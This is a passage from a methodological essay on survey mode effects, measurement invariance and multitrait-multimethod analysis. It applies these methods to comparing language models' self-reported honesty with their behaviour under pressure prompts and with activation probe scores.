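Hox and colleagues distinguish two kinds of measurement effect. In the first, the mode changes the average or spread of the answers but not the correlations between them. If everyone rates their loneliness half a point lower when speaking to an interviewer, the loneliest person still gets the highest score. In the second, the mode changes how people understand the question or arrive at an answer. Someone who sees four items together on a page may interpret each in light of the others, while someone on the telephone hears them one at a time. The correlations between the items may then change, and in the worst case the two modes measure different constructs.

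An invariance test can help distinguish changes in meaning from shifts. Changes in meaning should appear in the loadings or the pattern of factors, while shifts should appear in the intercepts or thresholds, provided they affect some items more than others.

A shift that affects all the items together is harder to detect. Cernat simulated two modes in which the true latent averages were 0 and 1.5, and gave five of the six items different parameters in the second mode. A model that let those parameters differ recovered the correct averages. Cernat then added a tendency in the second mode to choose the first answer option on every item. The estimated average was off by about one unit, because the trait estimate included the effect of this tendency. Modelling the tendency as a separate latent variable removed the error, but this requires suitable items, such as a balanced set of forward-keyed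 and reverse-keyed ones.

Hox and colleagues looked for both kinds of effect in the Netherlands Kinship Panel Study, which follows a national sample of people and their family relationships. The study used face-to-face interviews until 2010, apart from a few telephone and web responses. It then invited everyone to answer on the web, offered telephone interviews to those who had not responded, and offered face-to-face interviews to the rest. Of the 4,390 people who took part, 55 per cent answered on the web, 27 per cent by telephone and 18 per cent face to face.

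Because people sorted themselves into modes, the researchers had to correct for selection. They combined age, sex and education into a single number that best separated the three mode groups. They made a second number the same way from people's answers in the previous round, which had used face-to-face interviews. They then included both numbers in the factor model as predictors of the item scores.

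The researchers counted seven of the 14 scales as reaching scalar invariance, four of them only partially. One of those four, on support from a partner, did so only before the correction for earlier answers. Three other scales reached metric invariance, and three reached only configural invariance. The items of the last one, on whether the state or the family should provide support, did not form a scale.

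The scale on parents' obligations to their children shows how differences between the people who choose each mode can look like differences between the modes. It failed even metric invariance at first, and still failed after the correction for age, sex and education, but it reached full scalar invariance when the researchers also corrected for earlier answers. The corrections improved the level of invariance for only a few scales, however, and Hox and colleagues suspect that the modes themselves matter more than who chooses them.

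Hox and colleagues also discuss what to do when a scale fails by a small margin. The scale on dividing housework reached only configural invariance, yet its loadings in any two modes correlated above 0.99. But the loadings range from 1 to about −0.5, and with such a wide range the correlation stays high even when individual loadings differ. For example, one item had a loading of 0.66 face to face and 0.78 on the web. Hox and colleagues accept that a researcher might combine the modes anyway, but only after estimating the resulting distortion and showing that the effects of interest are clearly larger. This rule seems sensible for any comparison of methods.

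### What an interviewer changes

The clearest evidence about which modes differ comes from *Measurement effects of survey mode* (Klausch, Hox and Schouten, 2013). The researchers randomly assigned people from the Dutch population to face-to-face, telephone, paper or web versions of a crime survey, then compared their answers to attitude questions after correcting for eight background characteristics. For every attitude, interviews and self-administered questionnaires differed in measurement scale, bias and amount of random error. The researchers found no such differences between paper and web, or between face-to-face and telephone.

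People who answered without an interviewer had lower thresholds, meaning they agreed more readily. Their answers also contained less random error, which might make self-administered questionnaires look better than they are. Hox and colleagues note that showing several items on one page can make answers more alike without making them more accurate, but they also cite two comparisons in which web survey answers seemed more valid.

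A change of survey mode can also shift answers without changing any item parameter. Heerwegh and Loosveldt's *Assessing Mode Effects in a National Crime Victimization Survey* compares opinions about the police among 1,060 telephone respondents and 1,111 postal or web respondents in a 2007 Belgian survey. Three of the six items were favourable to the police and three were critical, so the researchers could model the tendency to agree with any statement as a separate latent variable.

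The loadings and thresholds were equal in the two modes. Forcing them to be equal raised the chi-square statistic by only 3.79 on six degrees of freedom, well within chance. People were also no more inclined to agree for the sake of agreeing when they spoke to an interviewer. Yet latent approval of the police was higher by telephone. The latent intercept differed by 0.57, but that is the gap for a hypothetical respondent aged zero. The gap narrowed with age because older people thought better of the police in the postal survey, while age made no difference by telephone.

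Heerwegh and Loosveldt attribute the higher approval to social desirability, the wish to give an answer that others will approve of. This is plausible, particularly as the survey was for the police, but selection could explain part of the gap. The fieldwork agency assigned people to the telephone group if it could find a landline number for their address, and it often failed to find one for flats. As a result, 4 per cent of telephone respondents lived in flats, compared with 41 per cent of the others. The researchers controlled for housing, age, sex, education and employment, but people with listed landlines might differ in other ways. The factor model cannot separate the two explanations, because a uniform wish to please and a real difference in approval can produce the same pattern in the data.

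Comparing answers with the facts can show whether people answer more accurately in one survey mode than another or just in a different style. Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008), in *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*, randomly assigned recent university graduates to a telephone interviewer, an automated telephone system or a web questionnaire. They asked about creditable and embarrassing parts of the graduates' time at university and checked the answers against university records. Web respondents disclosed more sensitive information and answered more accurately than those who spoke to an interviewer, with the automated system in between. So at least on these questions, the extra admissions on the web were closer to the truth.

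The researchers also found that whether graduates considered a question sensitive depended on their own record as well as on the mode. A graduate who never failed a course has no failure to hide. If only people with something to hide answer less truthfully, the bias depends on their true level of the trait being measured. The mode can then change a loading, and subtracting a constant will not correct the scores.

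In the large mode experiments that Hox and colleagues review, the factor pattern was always the same across modes. Many studies also found full or partial scalar invariance, and where invariance failed, the intercepts or thresholds differed more often than the loadings. The main difference is between modes with an interviewer and modes without one. De Leeuw adds that the risk of such differences is greatest when the questions are sensitive.

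There are exceptions on both sides of that divide. In one study that Hox and colleagues review, Melanie Revilla compared a Dutch web panel with face-to-face interviews from the European Social Survey. She found full scalar invariance and equal latent averages for four concepts. The samples were separate but very similar in gender, age and education.

Conversely, two modes can differ even when both have an interviewer. Zavala-Rojas, Keles and Schwarz (2026), in *Measurement Invariance of Survey Data across Face-to-face and Video Interview Modes*, compared in-person and video interviews in six European countries. Social trust reached metric invariance in all six countries and scalar invariance in four. Attitudes to immigration, on which people feel more pressure to give an acceptable answer, reached metric invariance in three and scalar invariance in two.

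The immigration items failed the metric test in countries including the Netherlands, even though Revilla had found scalar invariance for the same attitude between Dutch interviews and the web. Respondents were not randomly assigned to video or in-person interviews, so selection may explain some of the failures. Each concept had only three items, so the researchers had to assume the factor pattern instead of testing it.

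### From survey modes to language models

Researchers who study language models can avoid most selection problems by measuring every model with every method. The nearest equivalent in survey research is to question the same people twice in different modes, as Klausch, Schouten and Hox (2014) propose in *The use of within-subject experiments for estimating measurement effects in mixed-mode surveys*. Their design requires that what is being measured stay the same between interviews, and that the first interview not influence the second. It is hard to meet both requirements, because people may still remember their answers after a week, but their opinions may have changed after a year. Klausch et al. therefore recommend a control group that answers twice in the same mode, to show how much answers change with time alone.

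Both requirements are easier to meet with a model. Its weights stay fixed unless the developer updates them, and it has no record of its earlier answers in a new conversation unless a memory feature is on. The researcher does have to start a new conversation each time, because a question can alter the state that a later question in the same conversation is meant to measure.

Selection can still affect the results. A model that refuses to rate itself, or gives an evasive reply in a task, produces the equivalent of nonresponse. Activations have a coverage problem, because outside researchers can usually read them only in models whose weights are public. Suppose a researcher gives an honesty questionnaire to 30 models and applies an honesty probe to the ten with public weights. If average honesty differs between the two sets, the difference could come from the method or from the choice of models.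 Comparing the methods on only those ten models removes the ambiguity, but the result then applies only to models with public weights.

The survey findings are most useful when a researcher delivers the same questionnaire to a model in different ways. A researcher might put all 44 items of the Big Five Inventory in a single prompt or present them one at a time. Survey researchers face the same choice between showing a grid of questions on one screen and showing one question at a time. De Leeuw describes a web format that shows questions one by one, as an interviewer would ask them, and reports that it greatly reduced the differences between web surveys and interviews.

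Survey modes also differ in how they handle "don't know" answers. Interviewers usually do not offer this option, but they accept it and then gently ask again. Web surveys often either list it or forbid it. A friendly follow-up added to a web survey reduced missing answers as much as an interviewer's follow-up did. A researcher who lets one model decline an item but forces another to pick a number creates the same sort of avoidable difference. In all these cases the items stay the same, so the researcher can test their loadings and intercepts in the usual way.

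The finding that structure usually survives a change of mode offers little reassurance about language models. Hox and colleagues would have been shocked if a change of mode had completely altered the structure, because the experiments used established scales that had already proved reliable and valid in people. Language models give no such grounds for expecting a stable structure. As the previous section described, the five-factor pattern of the revised Big Five Inventory did not appear in the answers of three models, even before anyone changed the method.

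Checking answers against records is also harder for traits than for facts. When graduates report whether they failed a course, researchers can check their answers against university transcripts. Logs of a model's behaviour show only what it did in particular situations, so researchers who want to check its self-reported honesty must decide which situations count and how to score them.

The largest difference is that changing the survey mode leaves the respondent's task much the same, while the three honesty measures in the first section involve different tasks. A survey respondent considers a statement about the police and reports an opinion, whether on the telephone or on the web. The model describes itself in the questionnaire, writes something like a press statement in response to the pressure prompts, and isn't asked to do anything for the probe. A gap between these measures could come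 from the way of measuring, as in a survey, but it could also arise because describing oneself as honest and being honest under pressure are different abilities or dispositions.

Klausch and colleagues define a measurement effect as the expected value of Y_b − Y_a, where Y_a and Y_b are the same person's answers in modes a and b, so the definition requires both modes to use the same question. If a respondent rates the police 4 by telephone and 3 on the web, the difference is one point on the scale. Subtracting a probe score of −1.3 from a self-rating of 5 gives 6.3, but this number has no meaning because the two scores are in different units. Rescaling both scores to a common range would allow a comparison, but the result would depend on which models the researcher used to set the range.

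Klausch and colleagues note that their design would not be possible if the second interview replaced the original questions with different ones that should reflect the same latent variable. That case is close to this one.

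## How to compare methods that share no items

When a survey moves from the telephone to the web, the questions stay the same, so researchers can test whether each item's loading and intercept also stay the same. They cannot run these tests across ratings, choices in a task and probe scores, which share neither items nor a unit. They can still check whether the methods rank models in the same order and whether several traits correlate in the same pattern under each method, but they normally cannot check whether the average levels agree.

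### Saying 80 and doing 40

Suppose a model agrees with 80 per cent of a set of statements about being honest, then answers honestly in 40 per cent of a set of pressure prompts. The 40-point gap depends on how demanding both the statements and the prompts are, so it doesn't by itself show how much the model overstates its honesty. The same model might have scored 70 per cent on the prompts if the hardest had been left out, or 10 per cent if they had been harsher.

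In the factor model, each method has its own intercept and loading. When the methods share no items, these reflect the starting point and unit that each test's designer chose. Multiplying one method's scores by a positive number and adding a constant can produce any gap between the averages, but it doesn't change the correlation between the two methods' scores. The correlation can therefore be informative even when the gap is not.

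Saying and doing may also differ in difficulty. *The Campbell Paradigm as a Behavior-Predictive Reinterpretation of the Classical Tripartite Model* (Kaiser and Wilson, 2019) develops the psychologist Donald Campbell's idea that both are responses to the same attitude, with some harder to make than others. Agreeing that humans cause climate change is easy, and giving up meat is harder. Someone who does only the first may just care moderately about the environment. It would be puzzling if someone gave up meat but would not agree with the statement.

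Kaiser and Wilson use the Rasch model, in which the probability of a response depends on the respondent's level θ minus the difficulty δ of the response:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Suppose endorsing an honest statement has a difficulty of −1.4 and staying honest under pressure has a difficulty of 0.4. Four models with different levels of honesty would then get these scores:

| Honesty θ | Endorses statements (%) | Honest under pressure (%) | Difference |
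|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 0 | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 92 | 65 | 27 |
| 2 | 97 | 83 | 14 |

A single disposition produces both columns in the table, and no model misdescribes itself. A score of 80 on self-report and 40 on behaviour therefore does not by itself show a gap between the two. A larger difference in one model than in another does not prove that its self-description is worse, because the difference in the table falls from 40 points to 14 as honesty rises. A model that scored 80 on self-report and 10 on behaviour would be a better candidate for a real gap, because it would depart from the pattern the other models follow. Even then, the researcher has to assume that each response is equally difficult for every model. Training a model never to praise itself would break this assumption by making the statements harder for that model to endorse.

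Averages from different methods can be compared if some models are known to have the same level of the trait under every method. Suppose two of these anchor models score 90 and 50 on the questionnaire and 70 and 10 on the task. If both scores rise in a straight line with honesty, one questionnaire point equals 1.5 task points, and a questionnaire score of 80 corresponds to 55 on the task. A model that scores 80 on the questionnaire and 40 on the task is then 15 task points below what its questionnaire score predicts. A single anchor would match one point on the two scales but wouldn't show how many task points equal one questionnaire point. Thermometers have anchors in the freezing and boiling points of water, but nobody has an equivalent for honesty, and researchers can't get one from the scores they are trying to compare.

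Another option is to create shared items. Geiser, Burns and Servera (2014), in *Testing for measurement invariance and latent mean differences across methods*, treat mothers, fathers and teachers as three methods of measuring attention problems in Spanish schoolchildren. All three filled in equivalent questionnaires, so the researchers could test whether loadings and intercepts were equal across raters before comparing averages. People could rate a model's transcripts on the items the model used to rate itself. This would make judged behaviour comparable with self-report but would not help with counts of choices or probe scores.

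Putting scores from different methods on the same scale from 1 to 5 does not make them comparable. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, used such a scale for self-ratings, choices in scenarios and open-ended answers scored by another language model. They calculated the ordinary correlation and Lin's concordance coefficient, which also falls when two sets of scores differ in average or spread. For the open-ended answers of 75 well-known characters and public figures played by language models, the average correlation with self-ratings was 0.71 and the average concordance was 0.59. The lower concordance could mean that the characters exaggerated their traits, or that the scoring rules made a 5 hard to get.

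### Several traits by several methods

A correlation between two honesty scores is easier to interpret than a difference between them, but it could come from something other than honesty. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, describe every test as a trait-method unit, because its scores reflect both the trait it is meant to measure and the method it uses. To separate the two, researchers must measure at least two traits with each of at least two methods and put all the correlations in one matrix.

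The numbers below are invented. The rows and columns are scores for honesty, agreeableness and caution from a questionnaire (Q) and from tasks (T). Reliabilities are in brackets, and correlations between two measures of the same trait are in bold.

| | Q honesty | Q agreeableness | Q caution | T honesty | T agreeableness | T caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q honesty | (0.90) | | | | | |
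| Q agreeableness | 0.60 | (0.88) | | | | |
| Q caution | 0.50 | 0.40 | (0.85) | | | |
| T honesty | **0.45** | 0.25 | 0.20 | (0.70) | | |
| T agreeableness | 0.20 | **0.35** | 0.05 | 0.30 | (0.75) | |
| T caution | 0.15 | 0.10 | **0.15** | 0.20 | 0.10 | (0.72) |

Campbell and Fiske's first criterion, convergence, requires the bold correlations to be clearly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing. Honesty (0.45) and agreeableness (0.35) meet this criterion reasonably well, but caution (0.15) does not.

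Each bold correlation should also be higher than the correlations in its row and column between different traits measured by different methods. Honesty passes, since 0.45 is higher than 0.25, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.15. Caution fails, because cautious answers on the questionnaire correlate more strongly with honest conduct (0.20) than with cautious conduct (0.15).

The third criterion, which is harder to meet, is that two measures of one trait should correlate more highly than measures of different traits that share a method. Self-rated honesty correlates 0.60 with self-rated agreeableness but only 0.45 with honesty in the tasks, so the criterion is not met. When one trait is measured by questionnaire and the other by tasks, honesty and agreeableness correlate 0.20 or 0.25. The rise to 0.60 when both scores come from a questionnaire is evidence of a method effect, such as a habit of giving flattering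 answers.

The last criterion is that the traits should correlate in the same pattern within each method and across the two. This criterion is met here because honesty and agreeableness have the highest correlation in every case, and agreeableness and caution the lowest. Finding the same pattern is the nearest equivalent to configural invariance when the methods share no items.

Real matrices are often worse than this one. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren that Campbell and Fiske reanalysed, classmates' ratings of honesty correlated 0.12 with honesty on a word-association test. They correlated 0.15 with school drive on the same test and 0.74 with classmates' ratings of courtesy. Another study compared officers' ratings of their own leadership with their subordinates' ratings, and only one of the 11 traits met the second criterion.

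The matrix also helps when two methods are not fully independent, which is likely if one language model answers the questionnaire and another judges its behaviour. Overlap between methods raises all the correlations between them, including the bold ones, so the useful comparison is how far the bold values exceed their neighbours. Zhang and colleagues applied the first three criteria to six traits measured by self-ratings, scenario choices and judged answers. Their tests met all three criteria in 68, 75 and 63 per cent of cases on three sets of characters. Respectfulness and emotional volatility always passed, but creative imagination mostly failed, even though its scores correlated moderately across methods.

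What counts as a method effect depends on the purpose of the measurement. Campbell and Fiske point out that one tester's unwanted response habit may be the trait another tester wants to study. A wish to look good distorts answers to an honesty questionnaire, but an alignment auditor might well want to measure it.

### Trait factors and method factors

Researchers later turned the matrix into a factor model. In its general form, which *Method Effects and the Meaning of Measurement* sets out, each score depends on a trait factor T and a method factor M:

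X = τ + λ_T T + λ_M M + e

Trait factors can correlate with each other, as can method factors, but trait factors do not correlate with method factors. If the score X and its trait and method factors each have a variance of 1, and both loadings are 0.6, then the trait accounts for 36 per cent of the variance in the score, the method for 36 per cent and error for 28 per cent.

This division is what we need to compare methods, but the model often fails to produce it. In *Confirmatory Factor Analyses of Multitrait-Multimethod Data*, Marsh and Bailey obtained proper solutions for only 24 per cent of 255 real matrices and 22 per cent of 180 simulated ones. In the other cases, the calculation did not converge or gave impossible estimates such as negative variances. Small matrices combined with small samples almost always failed. According to Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the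 Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, the model often fails even on data simulated to fit it.

A small example shows one reason. Suppose three traits measured by three methods give nine scores, and the correlations between them take only three values. Two quite different solutions fit them perfectly:

| Pair of scores | Correlation | Solution A: trait part + method part | Solution B: trait part + method part |
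|---|---|---|---|
| Same trait, different methods | 0.36 | 0.36 + 0 | 0.18 + 0.18 |
| Different traits, same method | 0.54 | 0.18 + 0.36 | 0 + 0.54 |
| Different traits, different methods | 0.18 | 0.18 + 0 | 0 + 0.18 |

In solution A, traits account for 36 per cent of the variation in each score and correlate 0.5 with one another, while the methods are uncorrelated. In solution B, traits account for only 18 per cent and are uncorrelated, while the methods account for 54 per cent and correlate about 0.33 with one another. Both solutions produce the same correlations between scores, so collecting more data could not decide between them. Real loadings are rarely exactly equal, as the ones in this example are, but when they are close, small random errors can change the estimates a lot.

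One alternative removes the method factors and lets the errors of scores from the same method correlate. With this approach, Marsh and Bailey got proper solutions for 99 per cent of the real matrices and 96 per cent of the simulated ones. The approach assumes that different methods share only the traits, so in the example it would always give solution A. If B were true, the traits' contribution would look twice as large as it is. B is a serious possibility for language models, because the same training might shape both how a model describes itself and how a second model judges its answers.

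The psychologist Michael Eid proposed a different way out in 2000, which keeps a method factor for every method except one. That one becomes the reference. Geiser and colleagues describe the version for several scores per trait and method, which a researcher could get by splitting the pressure prompts into three sets. For each other method k, the researcher predicts the error-free score T_k from the error-free score on the reference method:

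T_k = β_0 + β_1 T_ref + R_k

The residual R_k is the method factor: the systematic part of method k's scores that the reference cannot predict. For an observed score Y with loading λ on T_k, two shares of the variance follow:

consistency = λ² β_1² Var(T_ref) / Var(Y)

method-specificity = λ² Var(R_k) / Var(Y)

Suppose the pressure task is the reference and a questionnaire score has a variance of 1. If 0.25 of this variance is predictable from the task, 0.45 is reliable but not predictable from the task, and 0.30 is error, then consistency is 0.25 and method-specificity is 0.45. The predictable part makes up 0.25/0.70, or about 36 per cent, of the error-free variance, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.60 between the error-free scores.

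These shares require only configural invariance, so the methods can use completely different scales. Geiser had earlier used the approach to compare children's scores on an ability test with ratings of their ability by the children themselves, their parents and their teachers. A related model defines a method effect as the difference between two error-free scores. It needs equal loadings and intercepts, so it cannot be used here.

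In Eid's model, however, honesty means honesty as the reference method measures it, including any bias it has. *Collapsing factors in multitrait-multimethod models* advises using as the reference the method that theory suggests is most valid or direct, or failing that, the one most unlike the others. Behaviour seems the natural reference for an auditor who mainly cares what a model will do. If the questionnaire and probe residuals then correlate, those two methods share something that the behavioural measure lacks, which might be a common bias or an aspect of honesty that the task misses.

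Experts disagree about which of these models to prefer. Marsh and colleagues propose returning to Campbell and Fiske's criteria, but applying them to correlations corrected for error and testing each comparison statistically. For studies of a few dozen language models, examining the correlation matrix directly seems wiser than fitting a statistical model with many more factors than the data can support.

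### Correcting for noise

Random error makes two measures agree less than the attributes behind them do. The usual correction, which Charles Spearman introduced in 1904, divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the reliabilities:

corrected r = r_xy / √(r_xx r_yy)

If a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.90 and a task has a reliability of 0.40, a perfect relation between what they measure would produce an observed correlation of about 0.60, the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Dividing by 0.60 corrects for this, so an observed correlation of 0.30 becomes 0.50. Without this correction, a researcher could easily conclude that the self-report is false when the task is just noisy.

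Correcting a correlation for measurement noise can also mislead, because it adjusts the estimate for the expected effect of noise without removing the uncertainty. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared models' descriptions of themselves with human ratings of their answers. Self-rated and human-rated verbosity correlated 0.40. The human ratings had a reliability of only 0.31, so the corrected correlation was 0.71, which looks like strong agreement. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for the uncorrected correlation ran from −0.18 to 0.70. Multiplying it by the same factor would put its upper end at about 1.24, and a correlation cannot exceed 1.

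The result also depends on which reliability the researcher uses. Repeating a question measures only how much a model's answers vary from run to run. Contreras's questionnaire scales had reliabilities of at least 0.93 by the usual index of agreement among items. Yet the questionnaire's ratings and short scenarios, which were meant to measure the same tendencies, ranked the models in unrelated orders (average correlation −0.07).

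Generalizability theory deals with several sources of error at once. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, illustrates it with simulated scores for 120 pieces of writing by learners of English. Three language models rate each piece under four wordings of the instructions, five times each. The variance of the scores then divides into parts, and the generalizability coefficient is

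Eρ² = σ²_p / (σ²_p + σ²_δ)

Here σ²_p is the variance due to real differences between the pieces of writing, and σ²_δ is the variance from everything that changes their ranking. For a single rating, Kishore's figures are:

| Source of variance | Variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between the pieces (σ²_p) | 1.089 |
| Wordings rank the pieces differently | 0.052 |
| Rating models rank the pieces differently | 0.154 |
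| Combinations of wording and model rank them differently | 0.072 |
| Variation between runs, and other error | 0.108 |

The last four add up to 0.386, so the coefficient is 1.089/1.475, or 0.74. Agreement between runs of the same model with the same wording is higher, at 0.93, because it includes the effects of the wording and the rating model as signal. Using five runs instead of one raises the coefficient only from 0.74 to 0.78, while using four ratings, from two models with two wordings each, raises it to 0.88.

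For comparing score levels, Kishore gives a dependability coefficient of 0.67 for a single rating. This coefficient also counts differences in severity as error. If one rating model is stricter than another, the averages shift, though the ranking may stay the same. The coefficient applies to wordings and raters that use one scale, and does not convert questionnaire and probe scores to a common unit.

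To treat the elicitation methods as a source of error, a researcher would first have to standardise each method's scores to an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Every method then has the same average by construction, so the researcher can study only how the models rank. If three standardised methods correlate 0.2 with one another, the reliability of their average is 3 × 0.2 / (1 + 2 × 0.2), or about 0.43, which is too low for a dependable honesty score.

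All the ratings can share a bias even when the coefficients are high. Kishore built a preference for longer answers into the simulated models' scores. Consistency between runs, the generalizability coefficient and agreement with human raters all looked good, and only a direct check against length revealed the preference.

### A limit that one factor imposes

With three measures, a researcher can test whether a single factor could account for their correlations without putting them into a common unit. Let each measure have a variance of 1 and depend on one latent variable ξ, also with a variance of 1:

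X_1 = aξ + e_1

X_2 = bξ + e_2

X_3 = cξ + e_3

The errors are unrelated, and the loadings a, b and c are not negative. A probe for deception needs its sign reversed first, so that high scores mean honesty. The correlations are then r12 = ab, r23 = bc and r13 = ac. Multiplying the first two gives

r12 × r23 = ab²c = b² × r13

Because b² cannot exceed 1, r13 must be at least r12 × r23.

Suppose self-ratings correlate 0.60 with a language model's judgements of behaviour, and those judgements correlate 0.70 with human ratings. If honesty alone explains the agreement, self-ratings should correlate at least 0.42 with the human ratings. If the observed correlation were 0.15, b², the squared loading of the model's judgements on honesty, would have to be 2.8, which is impossible because it cannot exceed 1. At least two of the measures would have to share something else, perhaps a bias towards the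 same confident tone. Random measurement error could not explain the low correlation, because it only makes the loadings smaller and the bound already allows for that.

Contreras applied this test to a trait called responsiveness, which covers adapting to and engaging with a request. Self-reports correlated 0.53 with the judgements of language models, and those judgements correlated 0.59 with human ratings. A single factor would imply a correlation of at least about 0.32 between self-reports and human ratings, but the observed correlation was 0.18. The interval for the shortfall included zero, so Contreras could not reject a single factor.

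Meeting the bound is weak evidence for a single factor. If r12 and r23 are both 0.1, r13 only has to reach 0.01. The researcher should check all three pairs in turn. Even if they all pass, the evidence is limited, because estimating the three loadings uses all three correlations and leaves none to test the model. A fourth measure adds a test, because a single factor then requires r12 × r34, r13 × r24 and r14 × r23 to be equal.

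### Choosing the respondents

A researcher needs a set of respondents to calculate any of these correlations. The respondents could be different models, repeated runs of one model, or one model playing many personas, and the correlations mean something different in each case.

To test whether self-reports can identify the more honest of two models, an auditor needs different models as respondents. But ranking models by self-reported honesty may have little to do with how honest they are. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* attributes most of the variation between models' questionnaire scores to response bias, whereas variation between people mostly reflects the trait.

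Repeated runs are useful for estimating reliability, but not for comparing methods. If every run starts a new conversation, nothing connects the seventh run of the questionnaire with the seventh run of the task, so their scores should not correlate beyond chance. Running both in one conversation would connect them, but then a questionnaire answer describing the model as honest might itself cause the model to behave honestly in the task.

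Personas produce plenty of variation, and they show whether a model follows a description in its conduct as well as in its ratings. Zhang and colleagues wanted to know this because they were evaluating models that imitate users. Their results do not show that a model describes its own usual character accurately. Personas can also be too coherent. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) reports that items correlate too strongly when text-generating language models stand in for survey respondents. A single dimension accounted for about half the variance in the models' answers, compared with around 30 per cent among people. If personas are that stereotyped, the correlations between methods may be too high as well.

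The choice of respondents can reverse the sign of a correlation. In this invented example, three models each adopt a candid, a neutral and an evasive persona. Each cell gives self-rated honesty from 1 to 5, then the percentage of honest answers in a task.

| Model | Evasive persona | Neutral persona | Candid persona | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 75% | 2, 80% | 3, 85% | 2, 80% |
| B | 2, 55% | 3, 60% | 4, 65% | 3, 60% |
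| C | 3, 35% | 4, 40% | 5, 45% | 4, 40% |

Within each model, self-ratings and honest behaviour have a correlation of +1. Between the models' averages the correlation is −1, because the models that rate themselves highest behave least honestly. This could happen if the developer of model A had trained it to be both modest and honest. Pooling all nine pairs gives −0.51, which describes neither relation. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) avoids pooling the two relations by estimating effects within and between models separately, using 11 models. An auditor could use model A's self-ratings to check whether a new instruction had made it more honest, but would pick the less honest model by choosing whichever of A and C rated itself higher.

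Comparisons between models also suffer from small numbers. For n independent models, the uncertainty about a correlation r is easiest to calculate after the transformation

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). If r is 0.30 and n is 25, then z is 0.31, its standard error is 0.21, and the 95 per cent interval for r runs from −0.11 to 0.62. The true correlation could be slightly negative or fairly strong.

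However, models are rarely independent. Contreras's 25 models came from 17 developers, and models from one developer often share training data and methods. If the 25 carried only as much information as 17 independent models, the interval would widen to between −0.21 and 0.68. Narrowing it to about 0.1 on either side of the estimate would require around 320 independent models. More answers per model would not help. Contreras collected 258,097 questionnaire responses and still had only 25 points for a correlation.

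## What drives a model's questionnaire answers

A model's questionnaire score depends partly on how the researcher words the prompt, which answer options they offer and how they turn the output into a number. It can also depend on tendencies unrelated to the trait being measured, such as choosing high numbers. Researchers disagree about how much the trait itself contributes.

### From an item to a score

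Serapio-García and colleagues put an introductory phrase such as "Thinking about the statement" between the persona and the item. They listed the answer options after the item, sometimes numbered from 1 to 5 and sometimes lettered from A to E.

Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, compared three ways of turning a model's token probabilities into an answer. One way uses logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. The researcher keeps only the logits l of the option labels and calculates

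p_i = e^(l_i) / Σ_j e^(l_j)

One way to measure a model's answer is to convert the logits of the option labels into probabilities with a softmax. If the labels A, B and C have logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Another way is to score each whole answer, such as "A. Strongly agree", by its perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns the text a lower probability. Each option's probability is then proportional to one divided by its perplexity. A third way is to have the model write its answer several times and count how often it picks each option.

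Counting written answers works with commercial models whose full token probabilities are unavailable, but it can miss less likely answers. Shen and colleagues note that an option with a 10 per cent probability has an 81 per cent chance of never appearing in five samples at a common temperature setting.

One study tested open models with up to 72 billion parameters on 206 questions from the World Values Survey, varying the style of the prompt and the order and labels of the options. Answers changed considerably under all three methods of obtaining them, though less in larger models, and the perplexity method was the most stable. Many models have one token for "A" and another for "A" with a space before it, and switching between them could change the answer to more than half of the questions.

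The researcher also has to decide what to do when a model doesn't answer. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, asked each item up to five times and left it out of the average if the model still didn't answer. Sühr and colleagues scored a non-response as 3, the midpoint. If a model answers 5 on six items and doesn't answer the other four, it scores 5.0 by the first rule and 4.2 by the second. The choice affects some models much more than others. In Shao and colleagues' study, DeepSeek-V3.2 left 37.8 per cent of items unanswered, while Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite left 1.9 per cent.

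The researcher then flips the answers to reverse-keyed items and averages all the answers. A high average indicates the trait only if the model responded to the items' content.

### Separating the trait from the bias

Reverse-keyed items make it possible to estimate how far a model did respond to their content. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, write the answer of respondent i to item j as

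x_ij = m + k_j(θ_i − m) + b_i + ε_ij

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ_i is the respondent's trait level and ε_ij is noise. The keying k_j is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The response bias b_i is positive if the respondent leans towards high numbers and negative if the respondent leans towards low ones.

On a five-point scale, a respondent with trait level θ and bias b should average θ + b on forward-keyed items and 6 − θ + b on reverse-keyed items, before any flipping. A higher trait level raises the first average and lowers the second, while a higher bias raises both. For example, a respondent with a trait level of 4 and a bias of 0.5 would average 4.5 on forward-keyed items and 2.5 on reverse-keyed ones. Half the difference between these averages, plus the scale midpoint of 3, gives the trait level of 4, and half their sum, minus the midpoint, gives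 the bias of 0.5.

The same reasoning applies to differences between respondents. Let σ_θ² be the variance of the trait and σ_b² the variance of the bias, and assume that the two are unrelated. Across respondents, the covariance of the forward and reverse averages is

σ_b² − σ_θ²

With enough items for the noise to average out, each of the two averages has a variance of σ_θ² + σ_b². Their correlation is therefore

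ρ = (σ_b² − σ_θ²) / (σ_b² + σ_θ²)

Adding 1 to both sides and dividing by 2 gives the share of the variance that comes from bias:

σ_b² / (σ_θ² + σ_b²) = (1 + ρ) / 2

A correlation of −1 means all the differences come from the trait, and +1 means they all come from bias. If trait and bias are related, the formula for the share is no longer exact, but the sign of the correlation still shows which variance is larger.

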